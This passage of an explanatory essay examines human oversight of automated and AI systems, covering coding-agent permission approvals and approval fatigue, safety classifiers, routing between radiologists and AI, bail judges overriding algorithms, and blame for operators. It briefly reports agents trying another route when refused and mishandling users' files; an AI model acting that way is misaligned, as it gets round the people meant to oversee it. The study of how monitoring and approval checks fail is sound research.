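| 2 seconds | 33 m | 67 m |
| 5 seconds | 83 m | 167 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 333 m |

These takeover times are only illustrations, but they show why supervision can work at one speed and fail at another. A driver who needs five seconds to take over would stop in time at 60 km/h, but at 120 km/h she would hit the obstacle before she touched the brake. She would need an earlier warning, a slower car, or a car that starts braking without her. A better explanation on the dashboard would not help if it took another second to read.

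*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies a related idea to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. People who only watch an automated system lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies, and then have to recover it when they are needed most. The paper argues that agents produce actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and does not measure how large the effect is.

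The driving calculation also applies to agents, counting actions instead of metres. If an agent takes one action every two seconds and its user needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will take ten more actions before it stops. Ten such agents running at once will take 100. Ten unnecessary edits to a draft are a nuisance, but a single command can delete a database, so how much the delay matters depends on what the actions are.

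### How people approve the actions of AI agents

Unlike a car at speed, an agent can usually stop and wait. Many coding agents therefore ask permission before they run a command, and the user can take as long as she likes to answer. The difficulty is that she gets many requests and wants to get the work done.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

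They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its auto mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides what to block. The reported figures give this table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands. Testers rejected only 6 (0.6%) of the commands that it missed, so counting every tester's rejection as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

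Testers also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely because they have approved so many. Some of the drop may instead reflect differences between the people who reached 50 requests and those who didn't.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not protecting their own files or projects, but 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands. The table contains only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the classifier also requires knowing how often it stops harmless work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

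Other studies of developers suggest why approval becomes a habit. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust, according to the study. Agents also tend to try another route when refused, so even a careful refusal can lead to more requests.

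*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. More time per request would not help much unless the user opened the script and read it. The reports can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents harm, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

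Some users seem to respond by supervising differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This saves them from reading every request but brings back the problem of the reading driver, since an interruption helps only if it comes before the harmful action.

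People may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may come from users preferring another approach rather than spotting a danger, but they at least suggest that people read the plans. A good plan still does not guarantee good actions. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers wrongly assumed that an agent would do what its plan said.

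*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes letting an agent take low-risk actions freely, requiring it to ask before risky ones, and forbidding some actions. It also recommends checkpoints from which a developer can undo what the agent did. It offers both as ideas to test. Sorting by risk leaves the reviewer more time for each request she sees, and a checkpoint gives her more time to act. A developer who discovers an hour later that the agent deleted a file can restore it from the checkpoint. But a checkpoint cannot make a published password secret again, so the agent has to stop and wait for an answer before publishing one.

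## Choosing who has the final say on which cases

Once the hospital has settled what the radiologist sees and when she sees it, it has to settle whose answer counts when she and the program disagree. There are five main ways to divide that authority:

| Arrangement | What happens to a scan | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides with advice | The radiologist sees the program's finding and signs whatever she thinks is right | She may know something about the patient that the program does not |
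| AI decides, subject to veto | The program's finding stands unless she stops it | It saves time if the AI is usually right and its errors are easy to spot |
| Both must agree | A finding counts only if both make it | One side's mistake is not enough to cause a false alarm |
| Routing | A rule sends each scan to her or to the program | Each can handle the cases it is better at |
| Splitting the task | The program measures the nodule and she decides on treatment | Each can do the part it is better at |

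The radiologist can replace any of the program's answers under both advice and veto, but the two differ when she does nothing. If she never opens a scan, it goes out with the program's finding under a veto and waits for her under advice. A veto therefore suits work where delay is harmful and most errors are easy to undo.

Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes research suggesting that people rely more on automated advice when they keep some control, but adds that their interference may make the automated system less effective.

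Dividing a decision between a person and an AI works best when neither has to redo the other's part. One natural division is to leave predictions to the AI and value judgments to the person. In pretrial release, for example, an algorithm could rank defendants by how likely they are to miss court, while the court decides how many to release, which is a choice about liberty and public safety.

### Requiring both to agree

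Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a nodule. The radiologist and the AI each find 80 of the nodules, and each also reports a nodule on 90 of the 900 healthy scans. Their answers might line up like this:

| | AI reports a nodule | AI reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist reports a nodule** | 70 with a nodule, 30 healthy | 10 with a nodule, 60 healthy |
| **Radiologist reports none** | 10 with a nodule, 60 healthy | 10 with a nodule, 750 healthy |

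The hospital's rule for combining the answers then determines which errors it makes:

| Rule for reporting a nodule | Missed nodules | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 20 | 90 |
| Both must report it | 30 | 30 |
| Either report is enough | 10 | 150 |

Requiring agreement removes two thirds of the radiologist's false alarms but adds ten missed nodules. It produces the fewest errors in total, but the best rule depends on how much worse a missed nodule is than a false alarm. The radiologist and the AI disagree on 140 scans, 20 of which have a nodule. Acting on a single report therefore adds six false alarms for each extra nodule found. The hospital should act on a single report if missing a nodule is more than six times as bad as a false alarm, and require agreement if it is less than six times as bad.

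The hospital also has to specify what "both must agree" applies to. If both must agree that a scan is clear before the patient goes home, either can keep her there by reporting a nodule, which gives 10 missed nodules and 150 false alarms. A company makes the same choice if it lets a coding agent run a command only when a reviewer and an automatic filter both approve. It will stop more of the dangerous commands, but also more of the harmless ones.

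Neither rule depends on who is right about a particular scan. The hospital could instead ask a third reader to settle the 140 disagreements, which takes more time but can avoid both kinds of error.

### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known argument for letting a human override a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, published in 1954, he imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the prediction, even if the equation works well for professors in general. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but anyone who hears about this one can tell that the professor is unlikely to go.

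In a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

A made-up example shows how easily this happens. Out of 100 professors, one has a broken leg, and the equation is correct for about 90% of the other 99. A person who overrides the equation only for the broken leg gains one right answer. If she also makes exceptions for ten ordinary professors, perhaps because they look tired, she will on average spoil nine right answers and correct one wrong one, which leaves her seven behind the equation overall. To avoid doing worse than the equation, she can make only about one false exception for every real one.

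An override is therefore justified when the person has information that the AI lacks, and that information is strong enough to reverse the AI's answer. Field studies can measure how often people meet this standard.

### Judges, managers and investors

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicts whether each defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

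It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in how many people they want to release, and a strict judge will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared the misconduct under each judge with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk.

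To fill in the missing outcomes, they used the fact that the court assigns judges to cases almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how the whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and could then extend the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group.

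At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the other judges, and the defendants they made exceptions for looked similar to the others' on the measures the algorithm used. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while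 the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. Such facts are like the tired professors in Meehl's example. The evidence on why judges differ is only suggestive, but it fits his view that real exceptions exist and that most people see too many of them.

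Most of the facts the better judges could have used were already on paper. Judges in this city usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes. If mental illness or lack of money repeatedly justifies an override, the designers could consider adding it to the algorithm, as long as the law allows it.

The 10% is an estimate for the whole group. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which of them use discretion well, even though judges averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each. A court that wanted to give discretion only to those who use it well would struggle to choose them.

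Managers who hire staff seem to have a similar problem. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. A manager made an exception by hiring one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

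The firms cared most about how long workers stayed, since half left within 99 days. The test helped them hire people who stayed longer. But when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires stayed for about 6% less time. If exceptions had mostly come from good private information, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers.

Managers who made many exceptions might have had weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% difference could be due to chance. Workers hired as exceptions did not seem to make up for their shorter stays by working faster, although output data covered only about a quarter of hires.

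The data show whom the firms hired but not whom they made offers to, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned down an offer. The study also compares managers with one another, so it cannot show what share of them beat the test. It does show that a high override rate can be a warning sign, but it was not one among the bail judges, since good and bad judges overrode equally often. A hospital therefore has to check whether overrides are right as well as count them.

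People can also override an AI by steering it before it answers. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI adviser. The study measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above a safe rate by how much that return fluctuates. After two quarters, each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and naming a particular stock with a 9.5% lower ratio. When the AI recommended several portfolios in one conversation, the last consistently performed worse than the first.

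The investors took on more risk, though their returns were not lower. They steered the AI towards fewer stocks, and towards ones that had recently risen. They bought about 10% of the portfolios the AI recommended, and these also had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they turned down. Financially sophisticated investors did as much damage as everyone else when they sent messages and chose among portfolios, but none when they named stocks.

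These are correlations over six months, and an investor is entitled to choose more risk, even if that choice would look like a mistake when judged by the Sharpe ratio. However, people who take more risk usually expect a higher return, and these investors did not get one. The AI was also not especially hard to beat, since its portfolios finished in the middle of a group of five major funds after two quarters and behind them over shorter periods.

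Of these three studies, only the one on bail measured how many people beat the algorithm. Its figure of one in ten comes from one city and one algorithm, and it may not hold for radiologists. But none of the studies supports letting everyone override the algorithm at will. A hospital could ask the radiologist to name the fact behind each override, such as an old scar that the program has no record of, and later check how often overrides for that reason were right. None of these studies tested such a rule, but it would help the hospital learn which reasons justify an override.

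### How routing works

Routing settles in advance who decides which case, so that nobody has to recognise an exception on the spot. The simplest kind uses the AI's confidence and works like this:

1. The AI answers each case and gives a confidence. A program that reads scans usually produces a score. A language model can state its confidence, or answer the same question several times so that the share of matching answers serves as one.
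2. The designers compare the confidence with the true answers to past cases and rescale it until it is calibrated, so that it matches how often the AI is right.
3. They look for a threshold, a level of confidence below which the human is more often right than the AI.
4. On new cases, the AI's answer stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the system hands the case over to the human, with or without the AI's answer.

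A program's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a hospital decide which scans to leave to the program and which to give to a radiologist. Suppose the program gets 85 of 100 scans right and the radiologist would get 80 right. If the program reports 85% confidence on every scan, it is perfectly calibrated. But the hospital can't use that number to choose between scans, so it has to send them all to the program or all to the radiologist.

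Now suppose the program reports 95% confidence on 80 scans and gets 76 of them right, and reports 45% confidence on the other 20 and gets 9 right. It is still calibrated and still right 85 times. If the radiologist would get 16 of those 20 right, handing them over to her raises the total to 76 + 16 = 92. But scans that are hard for the program may be hard for her too. If she would also get only 9 right, handing them over takes up her time without raising the total.

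Routing therefore works only if confidence scores distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. The human must also do better than the AI on the cases she receives.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The program that always reports 85% has an AUROC of 0.5, while the program that reports 95% or 45% has an AUROC of about 0.81.

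### Why 260 configurations gained nothing on average

Shi and colleagues tested routing on their questions about overseeing AI. They tried 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence measure, the method of rescaling confidence, and the pairing of humans with models. Their routing rules included following the more confident side, handing a case over when confidence fell below a threshold, and using both sides' confidence to predict which was right.

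Even the best routing rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The researchers picked these rules after seeing the test results, so someone choosing a rule beforehand would probably have done worse.

Confidence only weakly distinguished correct judgments from incorrect ones, which explains much of this. The AUROC of the AI's stated confidence was 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. The committee's confidence, measured by agreement among its three raters, had an AUROC of only 0.64.

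Better calibration could not solve this problem. Rescaling might lower every 70% to 60% and every 65% to 55%, which could bring the numbers closer to how often the answers are right. But a wrong answer that started with higher confidence than a right one would still have higher confidence.

Rescaling made confidence match accuracy better over the whole collection, but within individual datasets confidence was still off by 14 to 18 points on average. The researchers had fitted each rule to several datasets at once, so a threshold that suited questions about deception could be wrong for questions about household robots.

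More elaborate signals did not give consistent gains either. The researchers trained some programs to predict whether an answer was right from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and others to predict from past results whether to use the human or the AI. These helped on some datasets but not on others. A router that judged each question by its content found more of the AI's errors than one that relied on repeated answers, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers.

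Another weakness of a threshold is that errors the AI makes with high confidence never reach the overseer. These may be the errors the overseer most needs to catch, since nothing else marks them as doubtful.

Routing also did not work better when raters had seen the AI's candidate answers or its work on subtasks. The router already used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of the questions, so it gained little from raters who had learned the right answer from the AI, and some of the errors they had copied remained. Raters who had help on subtasks were also more confident, and the router chose them more often. Routing with them was 0.5 points less accurate than routing with unassisted raters. That difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to try giving people cases without the AI's answer.

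Even a perfect router can only choose among answers that a person or program has given. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that routing can never beat the oracle ceiling, however many people and programs take part and in whatever order they act. Ferrario defines "complementarity" as beating that ceiling, which rules out routing. The term usually means doing better than either the person or the program alone, and a router that gets 92 scans right does so when the program gets 85 and the radiologist gets 80.

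### Where routing has worked

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, a simple threshold brought a modest gain. Giving human raters the sentences that the AI was unsure about beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. The raters were better than the AI on those sentences, an advantage that was only an assumption in the example with 100 scans.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues reported a larger gain. Their system, CoDoC, decides whether to rely on a diagnostic program or on clinicians' usual reading. To set it up, a hospital supplies the program's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for past patients. CoDoC then estimates whether the program or the clinicians are more reliable at each score level. It does not need the images, so a hospital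 can add it to a program it already uses.

On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases, but for only three of the five commercial programs tested. These results come from past cases, so they do not show how clinicians would behave if they knew they received only the cases the program could not settle.

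Breast screening also provides the best evidence from a working clinic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Half of them had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the images.

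The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The number of readings comes from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
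| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial did not establish this. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, by the count in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

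MASAI shows that a radiologist with AI support can do at least as well as the usual two radiologists. It does not show complementarity, because the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of the marks on the images.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a larger German study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists, had similar results. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result.

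Results are more mixed when no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. They found 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women. In Britain, a new trial will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

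These systems had several advantages over the 260 configurations. Each dealt with a single question that clinics ask many thousands of times. Doctors eventually learn most of the answers, because cancers that screening misses tend to show up later, so the designers could test what a given score meant. Shi and colleagues had eight kinds of question, and their raters were not specialists.

In MASAI, the AI could also do less harm. It set the number of readers but they made the decision, so a radiologist could still find a cancer on a mammogram that the AI had scored low. In the routing that Shi and colleagues tested, a confident wrong answer from the AI was final. Cancer is also rare at screening, so on most mammograms a second reader has nothing to find, and removing her does little harm.

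Part of the difference comes from the baseline. MASAI only had to match two radiologists, while the 260 configurations had to beat both the humans and the AI. Some of the routing that Shi and colleagues tested would probably have met MASAI's standard, because the AI alone was already slightly more accurate than the humans. CoDoC did beat both the clinicians and the program alone, though only on past records.

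### Formal and real authority

A hospital's rules may give the radiologist the final say without giving her much influence. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has formal authority and has probability E of learning which option is best, while her subordinate has probability e of learning it. When only the subordinate knows, the boss approves whatever he proposes, so he has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

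A program that always has an answer corresponds to e = 1. If the radiologist forms her own view of 30% of the scans and signs the program's finding on the rest, the program's findings in effect decide 70% of the cases, even though she signs every report and the hospital's rules have not changed.

Bail judges have full formal authority, but the algorithm's recommendation still affects what they do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the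 consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps by giving the judge some protection from blame if the decision goes wrong.

Real authority can also shift with outside pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges gave the algorithm more control without making noticeably better decisions.

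Who has authority over a decision also affects how much effort people put into it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans build on Aghion and Tirole's work to model an employer who gives a decision either to a human or to an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the employer wants, but a person who does not expect to decide has less reason to find out which option is best. In the model, an employer who needs that effort is more likely to leave the decision to the human, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

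An employer could gain from a less reliable AI, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an AI finds the right answer in 60% of cases, and a motivated radiologist finds it in half of the rest. Together they reach 60 + 20 = 80%. The hospital then buys an AI that finds the answer in 75% of cases. The radiologist sees that her work rarely matters, stops looking closely, and finds the answer in only a tenth of the rest, so the total falls to 77.5%.

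Whether professionals really behave this way has to be tested. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found a larger share of the cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, so any loss of effort was smaller than the benefits. But women joined that trial over only 20 months, which is too short to show whether a radiologist who has spent ten years agreeing with the AI's low scores would look less carefully.

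## Giving responsibility to people who can act on it

A hospital that gives the radiologist the final say usually also holds her responsible for the result. Someone who can be blamed for a decision has a reason to protect herself as well as the patient, and how she protects herself depends on which mistakes bring the most blame.

Suppose she and the program disagree about a scan, and she thinks the program is wrong with probability q. If she overrides it and it was right, she gets 5 units of blame, perhaps because a lawyer can point to the finding she dismissed. If she follows it and it was wrong, she gets 1 unit, because she relied on a tool that the hospital had approved. Her expected blame is 5 × (1 − q) for overriding and q for following. Overriding is therefore safer for her only if

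5 × (1 − q) < q, which means q > 5/6, or about 83%.

If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would override whenever the program was more than 50% likely to be wrong. In general, if a wrong override brings k times as much blame as wrongly following the program, the threshold is k ÷ (k + 1).

In the example of 100 scans, the AI gets 85 right, and she is right on 10 of the 25 scans where they disagree. Suppose she has good reason to doubt the program on eight of the 25, and it is wrong on six of those, or 75%. On the other 17 it is wrong on four, or about 24%. Her results then depend on how others will blame her:

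| Blame for a wrong override, compared with wrongly following the AI | She overrides if the AI's chance of being wrong is above | Scans she overrides | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as much | 83% | 0 | 85 |
| The same | 50% | 8 | 89 |
| A fifth as much | 17% | 25 | 80 |

Only equal blame produces complementarity here. Together they do no better than the AI alone in the first row, and no better than she does alone in the last row, although her skill and information are the same in every row.

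The harm to a patient depends on whether someone missed a nodule or raised a false alarm. A missed nodule is just as dangerous whether the radiologist followed the program or overrode it, so the harm is no reason to blame her more in one case than in the other.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

The five-to-one ratio is invented, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that people do blame doctors differently depending on what the AI advised. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it when it recommended standard care, but did not judge them more favourably for rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead.

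Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards radiologists who had dismissed its finding. Keeping a record of the AI's false alarms may therefore help a hospital protect its radiologists as well as inform them.

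These participants read short written cases and did not deliberate as a jury, so the results are a rough guide to what a court would do. Real courts also see a biased sample of overrides, because a patient has no reason to sue over a correct one. A radiologist who hears only about the overrides that ended in court could easily overestimate how dangerous overriding is.

### Whether responsibility makes people check more

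Responsibility could also improve decisions by making people check the AI more carefully. In the 1990s, psychologists studied this with flight simulators, because pilots were relying more and more on automated systems.

In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended a response. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were always accurate. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared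 with 84 for students without it.

In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000).

The same approach did not clearly work with professional pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that those who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible, since researchers cannot assign a feeling at random. Pilots also know that their own lives depend on the flight, so being told by a researcher that they are accountable may add little.

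Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little on its own. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which emphasising that participants were responsible for the final decision did not help, but telling them about the AI's error rates and biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often.

A better AI may also give people less reason to check its work, as Athey, Bryan and Gans predicted in their model of decision authority. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. They had to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices against the applicants' scores in an international test. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of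 the time, and some had none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and all the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendation more automatically, and were less accurate than recruiters with the weaker AI. He concludes that an organisation may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI.

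That conclusion goes further than the results support. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's results as 72.3% accuracy without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two AI groups is only one percentage point, though it was larger on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence. One group also read that its AI had "made a few mistakes" and the other that its AI had made "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected how much they trusted it.

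The larger loss was the gap between the better AI, which would have scored 85% alone, and the recruiters who used it, who scored about ten points less. They would have done better by making no effort and accepting every recommendation. Effort helps an employer only if it goes into finding the AI's mistakes, and these recruiters seem to have replaced many of its right answers with wrong ones.

### When blame falls on someone with little control

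Even a careful operator can be blamed for an accident involving a system she could hardly control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame she absorbs protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed while flying from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without them. Control went back to the pilots, and the flight computer no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The two pilots at the controls were fairly junior and had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly.

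One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

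French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, along with the crew's mistakes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish argues that the rules encourage this kind of blame. Under American regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and the autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If that time is too short for a confused crew, only the pilot counts as having failed.

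The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and in theory they could have recovered. A person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. Elish objects that attention stops at the operator instead of reaching the people who designed the controls, planned the training or delayed a repair. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the error, and investigators had months to find it before the story was widely known. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

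### Green's case against human oversight rules

Lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and official guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

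Green's first objection is that most research finds people unable to do what the rules expect of them. They often defer to algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right, and training and explanations do not reliably fix this. The earlier evidence on overrides, such as the bail judges who mostly did worse than the algorithm, is consistent with this.

Green's second objection is that these rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. A government can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, and then answer complaints about its errors by pointing to the person who checks it. Green argues that if an algorithm needs so many corrections that nobody would trust it alone, an agency should improve it or stop using it.

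Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, before sentencing Eric Loomis. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those changes. The court relied on judges' discretion and did not settle whether COMPAS was good enough.

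The Detroit police provide an example of misplaced blame. They arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The investigation was poor, but the chief was responsible for using the system, and he himself had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

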